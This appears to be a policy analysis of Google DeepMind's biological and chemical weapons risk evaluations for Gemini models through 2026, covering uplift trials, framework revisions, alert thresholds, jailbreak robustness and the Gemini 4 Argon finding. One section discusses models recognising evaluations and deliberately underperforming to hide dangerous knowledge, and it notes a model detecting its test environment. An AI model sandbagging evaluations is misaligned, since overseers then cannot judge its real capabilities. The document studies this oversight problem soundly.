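The laboratory tasks also covered only part of an attack. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified the DNA work and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. Active Site notes that the harmless virus in the trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. A real attacker would face more obstacles, but might also have more than eight weeks. The trial did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

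### What this means for Google's verdicts

Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on the virology test, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, all of which Google also used to test Deep Think. Despite their high scores, the models did not detectably improve novices' success at the core laboratory tasks. This supports Google's view that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous. But the failures in DNA assembly came partly from inaccurate advice, so higher scores may still be an early sign that this obstacle is disappearing.

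Experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how much models would help the trial's novices. Google's expert panel may have made the same mistake when it found that Deep Think gave "substantial uplift." But the panel was judging a newer model, and it reported this uplift only for some stages of an attack.

Google's later finding of "minimal uplift" from Gemini 3 Pro fits the trial better, but the trial does not confirm it. Google DeepMind listed the trial among evidence that did not show the model giving an attacker enough help to cause additional harm at a severe scale. That is accurate, but the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting doubled odds, so it would probably have missed an effect of that size. It also tested older models.

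The forecasters treated the result as modest evidence. Parry and colleagues showed it to 65 of them. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change theirs, and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. For a hypothetical later trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, they gave a median risk of 0.7 per cent. They thought laboratory success was relevant to the risk, but did not expect the risk to rise in proportion to it.

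Companies cannot easily run such a trial before every release. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests used for each release are still reliable. This could work for Gemini because Google controls access to the model and can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial shows more uplift than expected. Google DeepMind wrote in November that it was investing in laboratory trials, but it did not say how much uplift in such a trial would put a model at the critical level.

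## 2026: Google cannot rule out the biological threshold for Gemini 4 Argon

By early 2026, Google was assessing stronger models than any the novices in the laboratory trial had used. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, reports that in Deep Think mode, its extended reasoning setting, the model could provide "highly accurate and actionable information" about CBRN. But its instructions for critical stages were not novel, complete or detailed enough to significantly strengthen a low- or medium-resourced attacker. Google DeepMind placed the model below the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and so below the critical level too.

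Three months earlier, Google had cleared Gemini 3 Pro largely because most of its answers lacked the detail an attacker would need to act on them. By February that reason had weakened, and Google's verdict relied more on gaps at a few critical stages and on how much of the information was new.

The result also helps explain the end of the 2025 alert. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model with extended reasoning, did not reach the alert threshold, though it was probably at least as useful to an attacker as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had been. If so, the threshold had in effect risen since August 2025, or Google had become stricter about what it counted as uplift.

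Google DeepMind wrote in the card that the critical level required help that would "significantly enhance the capabilities" of such attackers, but it had removed "significantly" from the definition in September 2025. Google did not explain whether its assessors had required more than the revised definition did or whether the card summarised their reasoning loosely.

### Version 3.1 of the framework

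Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the FSF on 17 April 2026. This version kept the definition of CBRN Uplift Level 1 and added a tracked capability level (TCL) for less serious harm. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if its help to low- or medium-resourced actors creates a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

| | CBRN tracked level | CBRN critical level |
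|---|---|---|
| Harm | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| What the model's help must produce | A material risk of attacks | Additional expected harm |
| Alert threshold | None specified | Set below the level |
| Required before external release | Assessment of the remaining risk | The same assessment, plus a safety case |
| Recommended protection for the weights | None specified | Security level 2+ |

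The tracked level fills a gap in version 3, under which a model's help in poisoning ten people might not have counted toward any CBRN threshold because the harm was too small. But Google DeepMind did not define the boundary between significant and severe harm, so outsiders cannot tell which level a given attack belongs to.

Security level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2, the level Google had cited for Deep Think, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and a round-the-clock search for intruders. These measures partly address the earlier criticism that SL2 leaves out insiders. But the level is a recommendation, and the company can accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

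Version 3.1 also requires Google to assess a new frontier model against the critical levels before its first external release. The critics of the Gemini 2.5 Pro launch had wanted assurance that Google did this, although the rule does not require Google to publish the results by then. In a footnote, Google DeepMind exempts low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the risk.

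#### Moving the alert threshold

Google can now respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, but only if the risk from the model remains acceptable and the model's abilities remain "distant from a CCL". It can also adjust thresholds if models improve too fast for the existing safety buffer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the critical level is 100 on some scale and that a model's ability can grow by half between tests. Raising the alert threshold is then harmless up to about 67, but a higher threshold would give too little warning. If Google had set the threshold at 40 and a model scored 42, raising it to 60 would avoid needless alarms and still leave a sufficient buffer.

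But the tests may not bring out a model's full ability. If they capture only three-quarters of it, a model that scores just under 60 is really at about 80, and its successor could reach 120 before the next test. With the threshold at 40, the equivalent successor would reach only 80, so the extra buffer that looked wasteful would have covered the error in the tests.

Google does not publish its CBRN alert threshold, so outsiders might not know if it changed. Google could say in each model card whether the threshold had changed since the last test without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

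#### What makes a risk acceptable

Google can still release a model that reaches a tracked or critical level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind says it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be released, what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and how often people have tried to misuse such models.

As in version 3, the framework therefore measures uplift against having no generative AI, but measures the risk of a release against a baseline that can include other companies' models. For example, an attacker might have a 1 per cent chance of success without AI and a 3 per cent chance with either Google's model or a rival's. Google's model would then triple the chance of success, but releasing it would add no risk while the rival's model remained available.

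That conclusion holds only if the second model gives an attacker nothing extra. Models make different mistakes, and someone who can check one against the other may do better than with either alone. If using both raised the chance to 4 per cent, the second release would add one percentage point. Google would need to test the two models together as well as separately before relying on a competitor's product in a risk assessment.

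The record of past misuse is also weak evidence about rare attacks. If three years pass without a certain kind of attempt, the true rate could still be as high as one a year, since that rate would produce three years with no attempts about 5 per cent of the time. And the record covers attackers who had older models.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

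### Flash models and a second alert

Google repeats the full assessment for a new version of a model it has already tested only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. It applied this reasoning to several models in the cheaper Flash line. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) contain no CBRN results of their own. In both, the company inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro's results that the new model was unlikely to reach any critical level.

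Google compared both Flash models with the last model it had fully tested, not just with the previous release. This makes it harder for many small improvements to add up unnoticed, provided the comparison covers the relevant abilities. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49 per cent on a long software-engineering test, compared with 12 per cent for 3.1 Pro, but Google DeepMind's published comparison of the two models includes no biology or chemistry test. Google said its assessments had found no material improvement in the areas the framework covers, but it did not give the figures.

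In July 2026 Helen King, who co-wrote Google's post on version 3 of the framework, told the news site Axios that the critical level had not been reached. That was consistent with the published record, although the latest full CBRN evaluation in it dated from February and covered Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google also set out a bioresilience programme in July. *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the launch post for that model, linked its updated CBRN safeguards to the programme and said they would still allow beneficial uses.

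Gemini 3.7 Flash came out in August and reached the CBRN alert threshold, a year after Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives more of the reasoning than the Deep Think card. Expert red-teamers found a modest uplift over what they could get from the web. Some obtained accurate and actionable information "across the full harm journey for both tested scenarios". Google still ruled out the critical level "with reasonable confidence", because the average red-teaming scores were modest and some details emerged only when an expert explicitly steered the model.

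The average is a poor guide if a few people can get much more help from the model than the rest. Suppose ten experts rate a model's help from 0 to 4, and eight give it a 1 and two give it a 4. The average is only 1.6, but two of the ten got everything they needed. Whether that is alarming depends on why they did better. If the two had rare knowledge of weapons, few attackers could do the same, but if they were just better at prompting, others could learn the technique or find it online.

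The argument from expert steering has a similar limit. It works well for an untrained attacker, but a trained microbiologist with modest savings might count as medium-resourced and be able to supply much of the steering.

Google's two CBRN verdicts on this model are also hard to reconcile. Google ruled out the tracked level because the model lacked the knowledge and "actionable depth" to complete priority attack scenarios. But it declared an alert for the higher, critical level because some experts had obtained actionable information for every stage of two scenarios. If the tracked level were a lower point on the same scale, a model close to the critical level should already have passed it. Both verdicts could be right if the two levels use different scenarios, for example a small chemical attack for the tracked level and an epidemic for the critical one. A model could then approach the critical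 level without reaching the tracked one, and ruling out the tracked level would be weak evidence about the risk of the most severe attacks.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the subject of this alert, was also far more accessible than Deep Think, the subject of the first. Deep Think had at first required an expensive subscription and had a daily limit on prompts. Google sold Gemini 3.7 Flash to software developers at an introductory price of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At that price, 1,000 exchanges with 2,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens each would cost $16.50. Price and usage limits therefore did much less to slow an attacker, so more of the protection had to come from the model's safeguards and from monitoring.

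The stronger safeguards did not greatly increase unjustified refusals. On Google's automated test of borderline prompts, these refusals rose by 0.25 percentage points from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, and by another 0.84 points with 3.7 Flash. The test covers sensitive subjects in general, so the change for biologists could be larger.

Google then used the 3.7 Flash results to clear other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, dated September, and *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) both rely on them. In the audio card, Google repeated its finding that 3.7 Flash had reached no tracked or critical level, but left out the alert. It also wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached no tracked level, although it had evaluated that model two months before introducing tracked levels. Google may have reassessed 3.1 Pro later, but it did not say so in the card.

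### The biological finding for Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google said it would not release Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, to the public for now and would restrict who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's full *Safety & Security Report* on the model is dated October. On 13 October, Google also published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a blog post by two of its staff, Dragan and Popa (2026).

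Google said it could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical level for biological weapons. In red-teaming, the model gave measurable gains over web baselines and earlier models in two scenarios. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google ruled out even the lower threshold "with reasonable confidence".

About two months earlier, Google had been reasonably confident that Gemini 3.7 Flash was below the critical level for all four kinds of weapon. It did not have that confidence about Gemini 4 Argon and biological weapons. As with Deep Think, "cannot rule out" does not indicate how likely the model was to have reached that level, but under Google's stated policy the doubt was enough to call for the matching safeguards.

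Two scenarios are enough to support a finding that the threshold cannot be ruled out. An attacker needs only one workable route, so strong results in a single scenario can be a reason for concern even if the model is useless in every other. Ruling out a threshold takes much broader evidence, because the danger could lie in a scenario that nobody tested. Two scenarios therefore support Google's caution about Argon better than they support the reassuring conclusion about 3.7 Flash.

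Only the gain over the web counts towards the critical level, while the gain over earlier Gemini models affects how much risk the release adds. If Argon also outperforms other companies' models in those scenarios, Google cannot argue that attackers already have equivalent help.

"Measurable" does not specify how large the gain was. If Google meant that the difference was statistically significant, it may have been substantial, because small panels can detect only large effects. With ten ratings for the model and ten for the baseline, and a typical spread of one point on a scale from 0 to 4, the averages would have to differ by about 0.9 points to be significant. If Google meant only that Argon's average was higher, the gain could be slight. A gain of either size could matter under a definition based on expected harm.

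Separating biology from the other weapons makes the finding much more useful than the Deep Think alert, which did not indicate the type of weapon. The framework has a single critical level for all four types of weapon. The separation also fits the view of Shah and colleagues that biological assistance is the most worrying kind.

Google's verdict on chemical weapons is bolder than its biological one, because a chemical attack large enough to count towards the tracked level may need less skill than a biological attack. Google could still be right if attackers can already find the information the model provides, but its confidence would then depend on an accurate web baseline, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro.

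### How Google tested the model

The CBRN chapter of Google DeepMind's report on Argon is about 12 pages long, and about five of those cover the critical level. Fixed tests come after the assessments of the two levels, under the heading "Additional static evaluations". Multiple-choice questions of this type were prominent in the evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their less prominent position here fits Google's move towards judging whole scenarios.

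Google DeepMind's CBRN chapter also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested, which could lead it to hold back dangerous knowledge.

Google had relied on automated checks for this in Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN tests, and the problem has since become more pressing. In February, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. In August, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a testing environment but could not get around its restrictions.

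If Argon held back during testing, the biological finding would understate the danger, and Google's concern would still be justified, because a model cannot give experts useful help beyond its ability. The verdicts on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are more open to doubt, because a poor result there could mean either that Argon lacked the knowledge or that it hid it.

The report has separate sections on independent outside testing for frontier risks in general and for CBRN risks. Outside tests are especially valuable for the three types of weapon that Google cleared, because the company has a commercial interest in clearing them.

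### Measuring the safeguards

Google DeepMind devoted a separate chapter to Argon's misuse safeguards, with one set of evaluations for coverage and another for robustness against jailbreaks. Coverage usually means the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards recognise when a user asks plainly, and robustness usually means how well they work when a user tries to get around them.

A system can do well on coverage, the share of dangerous requests it recognises, and badly on resistance to jailbreaks, or the reverse. Suppose a filter recognises 95 per cent of dangerous requests, but a skilled attacker can get past it in 20 per cent of those cases. The attacker would get answers to the 5 per cent of requests the filter misses and to another 19 per cent through jailbreaks, or 24 per cent in all. Raising coverage to 99 per cent would reduce the total only to about 21 per cent, while halving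 the success rate of jailbreaks would reduce it to 14.5 per cent. A company that reported only coverage could therefore make its protection look much better than it is.

Google DeepMind also explains in the report how it rates the severity of a jailbreak. The rating matters because a simple success rate counts a jailbreak that produces one vague answer the same as a universal jailbreak.

The coverage evaluations have a section on all CBRN risks, while the jailbreak evaluations have one on chemical and biological harm. It makes sense to concentrate on biology, where the unresolved risk lies. If the jailbreak tests left out radiological and nuclear requests, Google's confidence in those areas depends more on its finding that the model lacks the relevant ability.

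Google DeepMind's measures for Argon also include a trusted access arrangement called the Fairwind Program. Trusted access generally means giving vetted users abilities that a company withholds from everyone else. Google had not listed trusted access among Deep Think's safeguards. It could spare researchers some refusals, but it would make a stolen or misused account more dangerous, so the company would have to keep monitoring users after vetting them.

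### Argon and Deep Think compared

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Alert reached; critical level undecided for CBRN as a whole | Critical level not ruled out for biology; lower threshold ruled out for the other three |
| Main evidence | "Substantial uplift" in unspecified parts of an attack; general capabilities | Measurable gains over the web and earlier models in two scenarios |
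| Outside testing | Interim findings from unnamed groups, in a short summary | A dedicated section on independent CBRN testing |
| Safeguard measurements | None published | Separate evaluations of coverage and resistance to jailbreaks |
| Safety case | Prepared voluntarily, reviewed internally, not published | Required before external release if Google treats the level as reached; no section of its own in the CBRN or safeguards chapters |

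Google used the words "cannot rule out" about both Deep Think and Argon, but the Argon finding is more serious. Google had not finished assessing Deep Think when it used those words, and it later concluded that the model was below the critical level. It evaluated Argon more fully, and under a definition that seems to have made alerts less likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro could give accurate and actionable answers without reaching the alert threshold. If Google later revises its view of Argon, as it did with Deep Think, it should publish the new evidence, which it did not do for Deep Think.

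The disclosure about Argon is better on the threshold and the evidence, because Google identified the type of weapon and the comparisons it made. It is also better on safeguards, because Google measured them as well as describing them.

The rules on safety cases have changed least. Version 3.1, like version 3, requires a safety case before Google releases a model at a critical level to outside users, but Google's governance body still decides whether the case is good enough. The framework still does not require Google to publish the safety case or have an outsider review it, and Google still decides whether a risk is serious enough to tell governments about.
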